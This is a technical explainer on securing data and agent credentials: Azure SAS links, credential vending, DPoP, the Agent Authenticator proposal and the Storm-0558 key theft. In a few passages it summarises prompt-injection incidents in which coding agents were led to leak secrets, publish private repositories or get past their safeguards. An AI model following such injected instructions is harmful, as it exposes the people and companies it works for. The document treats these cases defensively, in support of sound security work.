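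Microsoft's researchers used an account SAS, which can cover everything in a storage account. When a user creates one, their browser downloads the account key and computes the signature locally. Azure doesn't record the creation or keep a list of the resulting links. An administrator inspecting the storage account sees that it is private and can't tell how many links to it exist. Logs can show which links people use, but only if the administrator has turned on logging for that account and pays for it.

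Azure also can't cancel a single account SAS. The owner has to replace the account key that signed it, which breaks every other link signed with that key. An owner with dozens of working links therefore has a reason to hesitate before canceling a bad one.

The account key is in effect a signing key, yet Azure returns it in readable form to any user with permission to list the account's keys. According to Wiz, attackers exploit this by signing a link with broad permissions while they have access and keeping it to regain access later.

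### Links tied to an identity

Azure offers two other kinds of SAS. A service SAS covers a narrower set of resources, and its creator can attach it to a stored access policy, a rule stored in Azure that the owner can later change or delete to cancel the link. To create a user delegation SAS, the creator signs in to Entra, Microsoft's identity provider, and gets a temporary key tied to that identity. The creator's software signs the link with this key instead of the account key.

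| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | Account key | Account key | Temporary key of one Entra identity |
| Maximum lifetime | None | None | 7 days |
| How to cancel it | Replace the account key | Delete its stored access policy if it has one, otherwise replace the account key | Revoke the temporary key or remove the creator's role |

According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the link grants only permissions that appear both in the link and in its creator's role. If the creator loses the right to write files, the link loses it too. But Azure Storage caches keys and roles, so a cancelled link may keep working for a while.

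A user delegation SAS would have limited the leak to a week but not prevented it, because a researcher with full control of the storage account could still have shared full control for seven days. It is also a poor fit for public downloads, since someone would have to replace the link every week. For public data, Wiz recommends a dedicated storage account with nothing private in it. Azure lets the owner open such an account to anonymous readers, so the download link needs no token.

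### What Azure allows today

An engineer can still create a link like the one from 2021 in a storage account with default settings. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* says that storage accounts accept the account key unless the owner disables Shared Key authorization. Microsoft's *SAS tokens for your storage containers* gives no maximum lifetime for links signed with that key.

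Owners can set a maximum lifetime for links themselves. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* explains that, by default, Azure still accepts a request made with a link that exceeds the maximum and, if logging is on, writes a warning to the log. Azure refuses the request only if the owner chooses "Block". It then also refuses links without a start time, because it measures the lifetime from the start time to the expiry.

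Turning off the account key is a stronger measure. All account and service SAS links stop working, while user delegation links continue to work. Some Azure services still depend on the account key and would lose access to the data, so an owner has to find and convert them first.

Microsoft added two restrictions to user delegation links in 2026. On its storage blog, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026) announced that a link can cover a single prefix. A prefix is the beginning of a file's path and works much like a folder, so a link for "contoso/sales" opens the sales reports in it but not the file "contoso/invoice.pdf". *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) described the other restriction, which was still in preview. It makes a link work only for one named identity, which must sign in to use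 it, so a stranger who found the link on GitHub could not use it.

### Credential vending

A person who creates a link must decide in advance what to share, but an agent often works out which data it needs during a task. With credential vending, the agent's software requests temporary access to a dataset when the agent needs it, and a data catalogue grants or refuses the request.

A data catalogue records a company's tables, where their files are and who may use them. Many catalogues support Apache Iceberg, an open format that stores a table as data files, along with metadata files that list which data files belong to it. Query engines such as Apache Spark, Trino and DuckDB find these tables through a standard API, the Iceberg REST catalogue. Unity Catalog, from the data company Databricks, supports this API and also has its own.

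Suppose the customer complaints that an agent has to summarise are in an Iceberg table rather than behind a ticket API. The agent writes a query, and its query engine fetches the data as follows:

1. The engine asks the catalogue for the table "complaints" and includes a header that requests vended credentials.
2. The catalogue identifies the caller and checks that it has permission to read the table.
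3. The catalogue asks the cloud provider's token service for temporary credentials that work only for the table's files.
4. The catalogue returns the table's metadata and the credentials to the engine.
5. The engine reads the files directly from cloud storage and runs the query.

Only the catalogue has permanent access to the storage. The engine gets credentials for one table, so the data doesn't have to pass through the catalogue, which would slow down large queries. The Iceberg specification also allows remote signing, in which the catalogue signs the engine's individual storage requests and the engine holds no storage credential. Support for remote signing varies. Palantir, for instance, offers both methods for tables on AWS but only credential vending for tables on Azure.

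According to Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access*, external access is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on and give the caller the EXTERNAL USE SCHEMA privilege. The external engine then requests either read access or read and write access to a table. A public preview extends credential vending to volumes, which hold files such as images and PDFs.

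The engine also needs a credential for the catalogue, and anyone who steals it can keep requesting storage credentials for as long as it works. Engines used to sign in to Unity Catalog with long-lived personal access tokens. Jiang and Das write in *Expanded interoperability with Unity Catalog Open APIs* that engines can now use OAuth instead, so both credentials can be short-lived.

Vended credentials are not always temporary. Apache Gravitino's *Gravitino credential vending* lists static options for another open-source catalogue, including the Azure account key. A company that chose this option would give each engine the key that signs account SAS links.

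### A session policy for one table

AWS stores files in buckets, and a catalogue gets temporary credentials from the Security Token Service (STS). The catalogue calls AssumeRole to take on a role, which is a set of permissions that a trusted program can use for a limited time. It can attach a session policy to the call to narrow the role's permissions for that session.

Suppose Acme keeps all its tables in a bucket called "acme-lake". The catalogue's role may list the bucket and read and add files anywhere in it:

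```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-lake" },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-lake/*" } ] }
```

The complaints table is under the prefix "support/complaints/". The catalogue sends the following session policy, in which a programmer has included the right to delete files by mistake:

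```
{ "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-lake",
      "Condition": { "StringLike":
        { "s3:prefix": "support/complaints/*" } } },
    { "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-lake/support/complaints/*" } ] }
```

Under AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the session has only the permissions that both policies grant:

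effective rights = role's policy ∩ session policy

| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a complaints file | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read a file under hr/salaries/ | Allows | Doesn't allow | Refused |
| Add a complaints file | Allows | Doesn't allow | Refused |
| Delete a complaints file | Doesn't allow | Allows | Refused |

The programmer's mistake does no harm, because a session policy can't grant permissions the role lacks. Acme can also attach a policy to the bucket. If that policy explicitly denies an action, AWS refuses it even if the role's policy and the session policy both allow it.

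The session policy is optional, though, and if the catalogue leaves it out, the engine gets everything the role allows, including the salaries. An inline session policy can't exceed 2,048 characters, which is enough for a few prefixes but not for a list of thousands of files. Vending is therefore simplest when each table has its own prefix.

Sessions created with AWS's *AssumeRole* last one hour by default, with a minimum of 15 minutes and a maximum of 12 hours. The administrator can set a lower maximum for each role, down to one hour. The maximum is also one hour when a program uses one role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining. A catalogue that already runs under an AWS role chains roles every time it requests credentials.

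AssumeRole therefore cannot issue the ten-minute credential used in the earlier examples. After an administrator withdraws the agent's permission in the catalogue, the engine can keep reading the table until its credential expires, unless someone also cancels the session at AWS.

### When the catalogue asks for too much

The cloud provider enforces whatever policy the catalogue sends, so an error in the catalogue can turn a credential for one table into a credential for many. The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Polaris security advisories* describe six flaws from 2026 in Polaris, an open-source Iceberg catalogue. Four of them could produce credentials that gave broader access than intended.

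In one of the four, Polaris issued credentials for a new table before checking where the user wanted to put it. Anyone with permission to create a table could name a location that belonged to someone else and get access to it, up to an entire bucket. OSV's *CVE-2026-42809* (2026) rates this flaw 9.4 out of 10.

Two other flaws involved table names. Polaris copied names into the policy without escaping characters that have a special meaning there, so a carefully chosen name could widen the policy. In tests on AWS, a user with no rights to a table could read, add and delete its files. On Google Cloud, credentials meant for one table worked throughout the bucket. The fourth flaw let a user change a table's settings so that Polaris skipped a check on the table's location. In some configurations, Polaris would later issue credentials for the unchecked location.

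Version 1.4.1 fixed these four flaws. Later releases fixed two related ones, in which Polaris improperly used its own storage access on a user's behalf. The second affected every version before 1.8.0, so operators need 1.8.0 or later. The advisories report tests by researchers but no actual attacks.

Once Polaris had requested too much access, only the role still limited what the credentials could reach, and operators can tighten that limit by using narrower roles. If Acme gave its catalogue one role for "support/" and another for "hr/", a faulty session policy for the complaints table could expose other support data but not the salaries. Separate roles take more work to maintain than one role for the whole bucket, but they don't depend on the catalogue's code being correct.

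### Copies and long jobs

A temporary credential limits how long an agent can fetch data, but the agent can keep whatever it has copied. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 38 terabytes takes about eight and a half hours, so a one-hour credential would have given a thief time to take about 4.5 terabytes of Microsoft's data. A four-gigabyte complaints table would take about three seconds to copy. Expiry therefore does little to protect most sensitive tables from a thief who is ready to copy them, though it blocks access to anything added later. Encrypting the dataset and releasing its key only to machines that can prove which software they run would make copies harder to use elsewhere.

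A long job can outlast a short-lived credential. A query that reads files for three hours needs at least three one-hour credentials. Apache Polaris' *Vended Credentials Reference* describes how the catalogue supplies the first credential along with an address where the engine can get a new one before the old one expires. At each renewal, the catalogue can refuse an agent that has lost its permission.

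Some combinations of software don't support renewal. Databricks excludes version 1.9.0 of the Iceberg software, and Palantir supports renewal for tables on AWS but not on Azure. Without renewal, a long job fails partway through unless the operator splits it up or issues credentials with a longer lifetime. Issuing longer-lived credentials is easier, and Microsoft's researchers made much the same choice when their first link expired.

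### Rows and columns

Suppose the agent may read complaints only from customers in the United States, and may not see anyone's email address. A storage credential can't enforce these limits because it opens whole files, and one file may contain customers from many countries along with all their details. Starburst, which sells a query engine based on Trino, calls such credentials coarse-grained for this reason. Databricks does not issue credentials for views, which companies often use to show people part of a table, or for tables with row filters or column masks (rules that replace the values in a column), so this agent would get no access to the complaints.

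Databricks has a second method, in which the catalogue itself filters the data. Jiang, Reid and Leon presented a beta version in *Introducing Cross-Engine ABAC* (2026). ABAC stands for attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to labels on the data, such as "personal information", instead of naming each column. The engine requests a table scan from Unity Catalog, which determines what the user may see. Databricks' servers then prepare a version of the data without the forbidden rows and values. The engine runs its query on that version, so it never receives the email addresses and can't leak them.

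Weeks, Blue and Tserakhau acknowledge in *Unifying governance across engines and catalogs in the Open Lakehouse* that this filtering adds delay and makes every protected query depend on another service. With ordinary vending, the catalogue is involved only at the start and at each renewal.

The Iceberg project has adopted a third method, called read restrictions. The catalogue sends the engine a row filter, such as "country = USA", and instructions for masking columns, and the engine applies them. There are nine standard masks, including one that leaves only the last four digits of a card number. Snowflake, another data company, stresses that an engine which supports read restrictions must abandon a query if it can't apply all of them. The method depends on the engine complying, because the engine can still read the complete files.

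| | Vended credentials | Filtering by the catalogue | Read restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engine can read | All the table's files | Only permitted rows and values | Complete files, with instructions to filter them |
| Row and column rules | Not possible | Enforced before the engine gets the data | Enforced by the engine |
| Suitable engines | Any that may see the whole table | Any that supports the scan API, trusted or not | Only trusted ones |
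| Main cost | Access is all or nothing | Delay and dependence on the filtering service | Administrators must secure the engine |

Read restrictions can't express every rule. Weeks and colleagues, writing for Databricks, warn that many companies' rules rely on lookup tables or custom code that the standard can't represent. Snowflake replies that the catalogue can apply a complicated rule itself and send only the result for the person asking. For example, if Lena may see complaints from her own region, the catalogue can look up the region and send "country = USA". This works when the result is simple enough, and the catalogue can refuse access when it isn't. Each company favours the method that suits its products, but both agree on what the engine must be trusted with.

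For agents, that trust depends on who controls the engine. Weeks and colleagues regard Spark and DuckDB as untrusted when users control the machine they run on, because those users can run any code and read the files directly. An agent that writes its own programs and runs DuckDB beside them can do the same, and a hidden instruction in its input could lead it to skip the filter. Acme could instead give the storage credentials only to a Trino server that the agent can query but can't modify. Read restrictions would then be enough. If the agent has to run the engine itself, only filtering by the catalogue can keep it from reading the email addresses.

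## The Agent Authenticator proposal: keys held in the agent's own hardware

Before an agent can get a short-lived token, it must prove to an authorization server which program it is. The scheduling agent in the calendar example did this with one credential at Acme and another at the vendor. If an agent acts on its own behalf and its credential is a stored secret, anyone who copies the secret can request new tokens until the secret stops working.

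In November 2026 Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, which would keep an agent's private keys in a security chip and have a separate process use them. Most of its parts already exist, including ways for a program to identify itself without a stored secret.

### Identity without a stored secret

Many hosting platforms give each running program a workload identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used standard for these identities, gives each program a name such as "spiffe://acme.example/support/triage-agent". Here "acme.example" is the trust domain, the organisation or environment that vouches for the name.

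SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, runs a helper on every machine. When the triage agent starts, it connects to the helper and requests its identity without presenting any credentials. The helper uses the operating system to identify which process opened the connection, then looks up facts such as the process's user account and container image. If these match an entry an administrator has registered, the helper gives the agent a short-lived credential and replaces it before it expires. The helper must also identify its own machine, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.

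*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) applies this model to AI agents under the name Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It treats an agent as a workload that keeps calling a language model and tools until its task is done, so existing workload standards can cover it. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, and its credentials must expire. The language model must never have access to those credentials, because a prompt injection could make it reveal them. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern, partly because they don't identify the caller. It leaves hardware storage for private keys optional.

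WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, has adopted AIMS. By September 2026 the group had replaced the July draft by Kasselman and colleagues with its own version, which is still a work in progress.

### Trading an identity for an API token

An agent can use its workload identity with another company's API only if that company accepts it. With workload identity federation, the agent exchanges a signed token from its own platform for one issued by the API provider.

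Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the set-up for its Claude API. An administrator registers the issuer of the company's identity tokens, so that Anthropic knows which published keys to check them against. The administrator then creates a service account (a named identity for a program) and a rule linking the issuer to that account. Acme's rule could require the identity token to name the triage agent exactly, and let that agent act as the service account "support-triage". At run time the agent sends its identity token. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule, then returns an access token.

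The rule can set a lifetime from one minute to a day, with a default of one hour. The identity token that the agent presents also limits it:

token lifetime = max(1 minute, min(lifetime in the rule, 2 × remaining lifetime of the identity token))

If the rule allows ten minutes but the identity token has only three minutes left, the access token lasts six. By default, Anthropic also refuses an identity token whose serial number it has already seen, so a thief who finds a used token in a log can't exchange it again.

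These tokens are short-lived, but their default scope gives the same access as an API key for the whole workspace. Companies can also leave a static key in place by accident. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), which announced general availability on 17 June, notes that API keys still work alongside federation. If an API key is still set in the agent's environment, Anthropic's software uses it ahead of the federated identity.

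OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange, which accepts certificates and identity tokens, including SPIFFE's. A rule may end in a wildcard, so a careless administrator could let every code repository in a company obtain tokens meant for only one of them. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, access tokens last at most an hour and expire no later than the identity token or certificate exchanged for them. Calls to OpenAI's administrative API still need an API key.

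The large cloud providers have also built identities for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a SPIFFE name for each agent and a certificate that Google replaces every 24 hours. In Microsoft's *Agent identities*, an agent has no credentials of its own and gets its tokens through a shared template called a blueprint. For production, Microsoft recommends that the blueprint use a managed identity, its form of workload identity, but it still permits stored client secrets. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* covers agents that use AWS roles, OAuth tokens or API keys for outside tools.

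An agent can now use the main model providers and clouds without a static key. It may still need one for a smaller company's API, and Google's product includes a vault for these keys.

Federation moves the risk to whoever signs the identity tokens. A thief with that signing key could impersonate any workload the issuer vouches for. OpenAI keeps a copy of an issuer's published key set for ten minutes, so it might accept a forged identity token for that long after the issuer removes the stolen key. An access token obtained at the end of those ten minutes would work for up to another hour.

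Shared credentials are another problem. In *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft, Carleton (2026) observes that the person who creates an agent often has no authority to set up credentials for it, so companies let all their agents share one credential, and the service can't tell which agent did what. The draft proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a statement naming each one, and that services accept new agents without prior registration. That statement is currently a bearer token, and Carleton lists binding it to a key as unfinished work.

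### DPoP: a proof with every request

OpenAI's access tokens are bearer tokens too. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published in 2023 as RFC 9449, binds a token to a key that the agent holds.

The agent creates a key pair and sends the authorization server a signed proof along with its request for a token. The server hashes the public key from the proof and puts the result, called a thumbprint, into the access token. For a common type of elliptic-curve key the calculation is:

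```
jkt = base64url( SHA-256( {"crv":"P-256","kty":"EC","x":"…","y":"…"} ) )
```

The four fields are the curve, the key type and the two coordinates of the public key, always in this order and without spaces, so that everyone computes the same hash. Base64url writes the hash as ordinary characters. Lena's calendar token would then contain one more claim, where "cnf" is short for confirmation:

```
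"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO…A4I" }
```

Every time the agent calls the calendar API, it sends the token and a new proof. The proof is a small JWT that the agent signs with its private key:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| typ (header) | dpop+jwt | This is a DPoP proof |
| alg (header) | ES256 | The signature algorithm |
| jwk (header) | {"kty":"EC", …} | The agent's public key |
| jti | e1j3…bKw | A serial number for this proof alone |
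| htm | GET | The HTTP method |
| htu | api.calendar.example/lena-work/events | The address, without anything after a question mark |
| iat | 09:00:03 | When the agent made the proof |
| ath | fUHy…QEo | A hash of the access token |
| nonce | eyJ7…x9Q | A value from the server, if it asks for one |

The API checks the token as usual, then checks the proof's signature against the public key in the proof. It hashes that key and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token. An attacker can put their own public key in a proof and sign it correctly, but the key's hash won't match that thumbprint. The method, address and token hash in the proof must also match the request, and the proof's time must be recent.

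Without a nonce, an attacker who controls the agent for only a minute could have it sign many proofs with future timestamps and use them later. If the API requires each proof to include a nonce that it has just issued, the attacker can't prepare those proofs in advance.

DPoP also helps protect refresh tokens. When an agent has no credential of its own, as is usual for programs on laptops, the authorization server binds the refresh token to the same key. Someone who steals the 90-day refresh token from the earlier example can't use it to renew access without that key.

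A proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so anyone who intercepts a token and an unused proof for "send message" could attach a different message. Encryption in transit makes interception difficult, but some companies decrypt traffic at a proxy before it reaches the API. Kasselman and colleagues also describe HTTP Message Signatures, which let an agent sign a digest of the body along with the method and address.

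### The certificate-based alternative

RFC 8705, from 2020, binds a token to a certificate instead. It relies on mutual TLS, a version of the encrypted connection behind HTTPS in which the client presents a certificate as well as the server. While setting up the connection, the client signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the certificate's private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the certificate into the token:

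```
"cnf": { "x5t#S256": "bwcK…MM2" }
```

The API compares this hash with the certificate on the current connection, so the agent doesn't need to sign a proof for each request. But if a proxy or load balancer ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the API, the API can't check the certificate unless the proxy forwards its details. An agent that renews its certificate also needs a new token, because the hash has changed. Google uses both methods, with certificates for calls up to its agent gateway and DPoP for calls beyond it.

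| What the thief has | Bearer token | DPoP | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | Full use until it expires | No use | No use |
| Token and one unused proof | Does not arise | One method at one address, while the proof is fresh | Does not arise |
| Token and a copy of the private key | Full use until it expires | Full use until it expires | Full use until it expires |
| Control of the agent | Full use | Full use | Full use |

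OpenAI's certificate exchange looks similar but gives less protection. The agent must present a certificate with each call, but OpenAI checks it separately from the token. A thief inside the same company could therefore combine a stolen token with another certificate that OpenAI accepts.

With key binding, an attacker needs the private key as well as the token. The example command in Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* reads that key from a file inside the agent's container. A malicious package that can read the file can steal both.

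### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design applies the idea behind passkeys to agents. A passkey is a key pair that a person's phone or computer creates for one website, often keeping the private key in a security chip. The browser determines which site is requesting a signature, so a fake site can't get one meant for the real site. An agent can't use a passkey without a person, because the device requires that person's fingerprint, face or PIN each time.

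In the proposal, the Agent Authenticator is a background process that runs with different privileges from the agent. It creates one key pair for each agent and service, and keeps the private keys in hardware. The runtime, which starts the agent and controls its network connections, sends the authenticator the identity of the service the agent has reached. The model can request an action but can't choose the address that goes into the signature.

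Suppose Lena wants a coding agent to work on Acme's website. Registration takes four steps:

1. The runtime contacts the code-hosting service, which replies with a random number.
2. The authenticator creates a key pair for that service and obtains an attestation, signed evidence from the hardware about where the private key is kept. The evidence includes the random number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
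3. The authenticator shows Lena a plain-language version of the agent's mandate, and she signs it with her passkey.
4. The service checks the attestation, the mandate and Lena's signature. It stores the agent's public key under her account as a credential that she can revoke separately.

The mandate sets the agent's limits:

| Part of the mandate | Lena's choice |
|---|---|
| Agent | Thumbprint of the agent's public key |
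| Authenticator and minimum protection | Her laptop, level AL2 |
| Service | The code-hosting service |
| Permitted actions | Read and change the repository "acme/website" |
| Actions that need fresh approval | Publish a release |
| Passing work to other agents | No |
| Expiry | 18:00 today |

The permitted actions use the structured format of Rich Authorization Requests. When a person signs in with a passkey, the device normally signs a random challenge from the website. In this proposal, the authenticator supplies a hash of the mandate as the challenge instead, so existing phones and security keys could sign mandates without modification.

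When the agent connects to the service later, the authenticator compares the requested action with the mandate. If the mandate permits it, the authenticator signs a record containing the service's address, a new challenge from the service, the action, the mandate's hash and a counter that must rise each time. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key, so the service revokes the credential. If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token that DPoP binds to the agent's key.

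When the agent tries to publish a release, Lena's phone shows her that action. Her approval covers a hash of the exact record, so the agent can't reuse the approval for another release. AIMS is less strict about approval. It says a click in the agent's own interface is not enough and the authorization server must make the final decision, but it doesn't require the person to sign the action.

If Lena had allowed the agent to delegate work to a second agent, the second agent would get its own key and a mandate no wider than the first agent's. For companies that use ID-JAG, the authenticator's statement can identify the agent while the identity provider keeps control of policy. The authenticator also records every action it signs or refuses. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, and services receive the latest hash with each signature. An administrator could stop the authenticator,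 but this would leave a visible gap in the records.

Services would not need to understand every chip maker's format for attestations, because the design sorts them into four levels:

| Level | Where the keys are | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | In a protected environment that also isolates the agent's code | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro Enclaves |
| AL2 | In a security chip, with ordinary software around it | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave |
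| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or the agent has only a cloud workload identity | |
| AL0 | In software | A key in a file |

Most business laptops have a security component called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), so Lena's agent could reach AL2. An agent in the cloud could reach AL3. The key on Lena's laptop can't leave its chip, so if she moved her task to the cloud, the agent there would get a new key under an equal or narrower mandate.

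### Attestation and the keys to a dataset

Attestation relies on a private key that the manufacturer builds into a chip or processor, or that the hardware derives from a built-in secret. The manufacturer issues certificates for the matching public key. When a service sends a random number, the hardware signs a statement containing that number and facts about itself. These can include the public key of a newly created key pair and a measurement, which is a hash of the software that the machine loaded. A verifier uses the certificates to trace the signature to the manufacturer and compares the measurement with the expected value.

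Cloud providers can use the same evidence to decide whether to release a decryption key. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines, Acme could protect the complaints table from the previous case as follows:

1. Acme encrypts the table with a data key, then has its KMS encrypt the data key. It stores both encrypted items together.
2. Acme builds a machine image containing a query engine and records the image's hash.
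3. In the KMS key's policy, Acme permits decryption only for an enclave whose attestation contains that hash.
4. The enclave starts, creates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation that includes its public key and the image's hash.
5. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS. The KMS checks the attestation and returns the data key, encrypted so that only this enclave can open it.
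6. The enclave decrypts the data key and then the table in its own memory.

Someone who copies the files from storage now gets only encrypted data. Even an administrator of the machine that hosts the enclave can't read the data key in transit. Acme has to block decryption outside the enclave in the KMS policy, or anyone with general permission to use the KMS key could decrypt the data without going through the enclave.

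Ganesan proposes the same check for an agent's own keys in the cloud. If an attacker altered the agent's machine image, the image's hash would change and the key service would not release the keys.

The measurement identifies the image but doesn't show that its software is safe. Every update changes the hash, so Acme has to approve each new image. It also has to withdraw approval of the old one, or a version with a known flaw can still get the data key. The measurement doesn't cover code that an agent writes after the machine starts. If Acme put the agent and the query engine in the same enclave, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to decrypt the table and send it elsewhere. Acme would do better to put only the query engine in the enclave, have the agent send it queries, and limit what the engine returns.

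### Five incidents, and how far the estimates go

Ganesan estimates how the design would have changed five incidents. Nobody has built a full Agent Authenticator, so the estimates are qualitative and based on incident reports, not on tests or measurements.

| Incident | What happened | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue (2025) | An agent published private repositories | Contained | The mandate names the permitted repositories |
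| Comment and Control (2026) | A crafted pull-request title made coding agents leak secrets from build systems | Blocked | The agent's environment contains no secrets |
| Coding-agent exploits (2025–2026) | Branch names and settings files got past the agents' safeguards | Contained | The checks run outside the agent |
| Nx (2025) | Malicious packages collected credentials from developers' machines | Blocked | Malware can't read the hardware keys |
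| Shai-Hulud (2025–2026) | A worm stole publishing tokens and spread through its victims' packages | Blocked | A person must approve each publication |

The Nx estimate is too generous for most real machines because it assumes there are no credentials on the disk. Developers also keep credentials for their own use, and the design changes only their agents' credentials. For services that don't support the design, the authenticator would get an ordinary token through a broker and hide it from the model. This keeps the token out of prompts, but it is still a bearer token. Trail of Bits found that many services behind MCP servers didn't even support OAuth, so the broker might be needed often at first.

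The proposal would only contain the GitHub attack. If Lena's mandate covered both a private and a public repository because the task needed them, a malicious issue could still lead the agent to copy text from the private one to the public one. The service's checks would pass, because the key and mandate would be valid and both actions permitted.

Hardware stops an attacker from stealing the key, but an attacker who misleads the model doesn't need to steal it. In a message to the WIMSE group, *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, Bu (2026) argues that separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans still helps, because the credential component can enforce a narrower policy even when an injection has confused the planner. The Agent Authenticator makes that separation, and how much it helps depends on how narrow the mandate is.

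### Which process is asking?

On a laptop, the authenticator must also restrict which programs may request signatures. Ganesan proposes that it sign only for processes it launched, recognising them by their lineage (which process started which) and, where possible, by their code signatures. Most desktop operating systems can't attest to this, so the check relies on software that an administrator-level attacker can defeat.

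Lineage has a weakness even without such an attacker. Coding agents routinely install packages, and a package's installation script runs as a subprocess of the agent. A malicious script would therefore belong to the approved family of processes and might be able to request anything in the mandate that doesn't need a person's approval. Ganesan suggests, as future work, running the agent in its own small virtual machine. This would separate the agent from the rest of the laptop, but not from a package it installs inside the virtual machine.

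Fresh approval is the defence against both a misled agent and a malicious subprocess, but it depends on people reading what they approve. Agents that ask too often can train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this danger to attacks in which criminals send sign-in prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one. Ganesan's design requires approval only for actions listed in the mandate and shows people exactly what they are signing. A short list means fewer prompts but lets a misled agent do more without approval. Ganesan says user studies would be needed to find out whether people read the prompts carefully.

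The proposal gives no performance figures, although DPoP needs a signature for every request and security chips can be slow. Its security argument is informal, and a mathematical check of the protocol is still to come. Services could use a chip's attestations to recognise the same machine in different places. Sending them only the assurance level reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Other proposals for agent keys

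AAuth, a draft protocol by Dick Hardt, also gives each agent a signing key and has it sign every request. Ganesan notes that platform attestation is optional in AAuth. An agent without suitable hardware can therefore use the protocol, but the service may not know whether someone could have copied the agent's key.

Condition-bounded credentials, from another 2026 draft, keep keys in a TPM and allow their use only while a verified user is present at the machine. If Lena leaves her laptop at six, the agent's credentials stop working. That would prevent malware from using them overnight, but it would also stop any legitimate overnight work. Under Ganesan's design, the agent could continue until its mandate expired, and Lena could approve a release from her phone. The presence check suits agents that help someone at a desk, while mandates suit agents in the cloud or on long tasks.

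Government guidance is at an earlier stage. On 5 February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The centre invited comments until 2 April. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

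NIST's later post drew on those comments. It recommends giving agents their own identities instead of a user's password, replacing static keys with short-lived tokens that are each valid for one audience, and using DPoP to guard against token theft. NIST expects people to keep running agents on their own computers, even though cloud machines offer better hardware protection, and suggests confining those agents to sandboxes. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for super intelligence, says the centre has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as planned.

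## The Storm-0558 theft: Microsoft moves its signing keys into hardware

An agent that keeps its own key in a security chip still depends on the key its issuer uses to sign tokens. In 2023 hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

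The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and R. Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time of Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. It didn't need passwords, because a mail service accepts a valid token as proof that the user has already signed in.

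### How a customer noticed

On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail. The next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. It used the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailbox contents. The staff had worked out which applications normally read the department's mail, and the rule flagged departures from that pattern. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

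Microsoft sold this log only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first dated the access to 21 June, but later records showed it went back to at least 6 June. Microsoft could turn on detailed logging for Commerce from then on but had no earlier entries to provide. Tests by the US cybersecurity agency CISA indicated that reading mail this way would always have left entries in the log.

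Investigators first suspected infected devices or stolen credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices because it thought the group was stealing tokens from them. On 26 June Microsoft found that its identity system had never issued the tokens. Someone had signed them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for personal consumer accounts such as Hotmail. In the board's timeline, Microsoft cancelled that key on 24 June, two days before this discovery, so one of the dates may be slightly off.

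### How the key got out

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. They ranged from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer calculating a private key from a public one. Microsoft had not confirmed any of them by the end of the board's review, nine months after the discovery.

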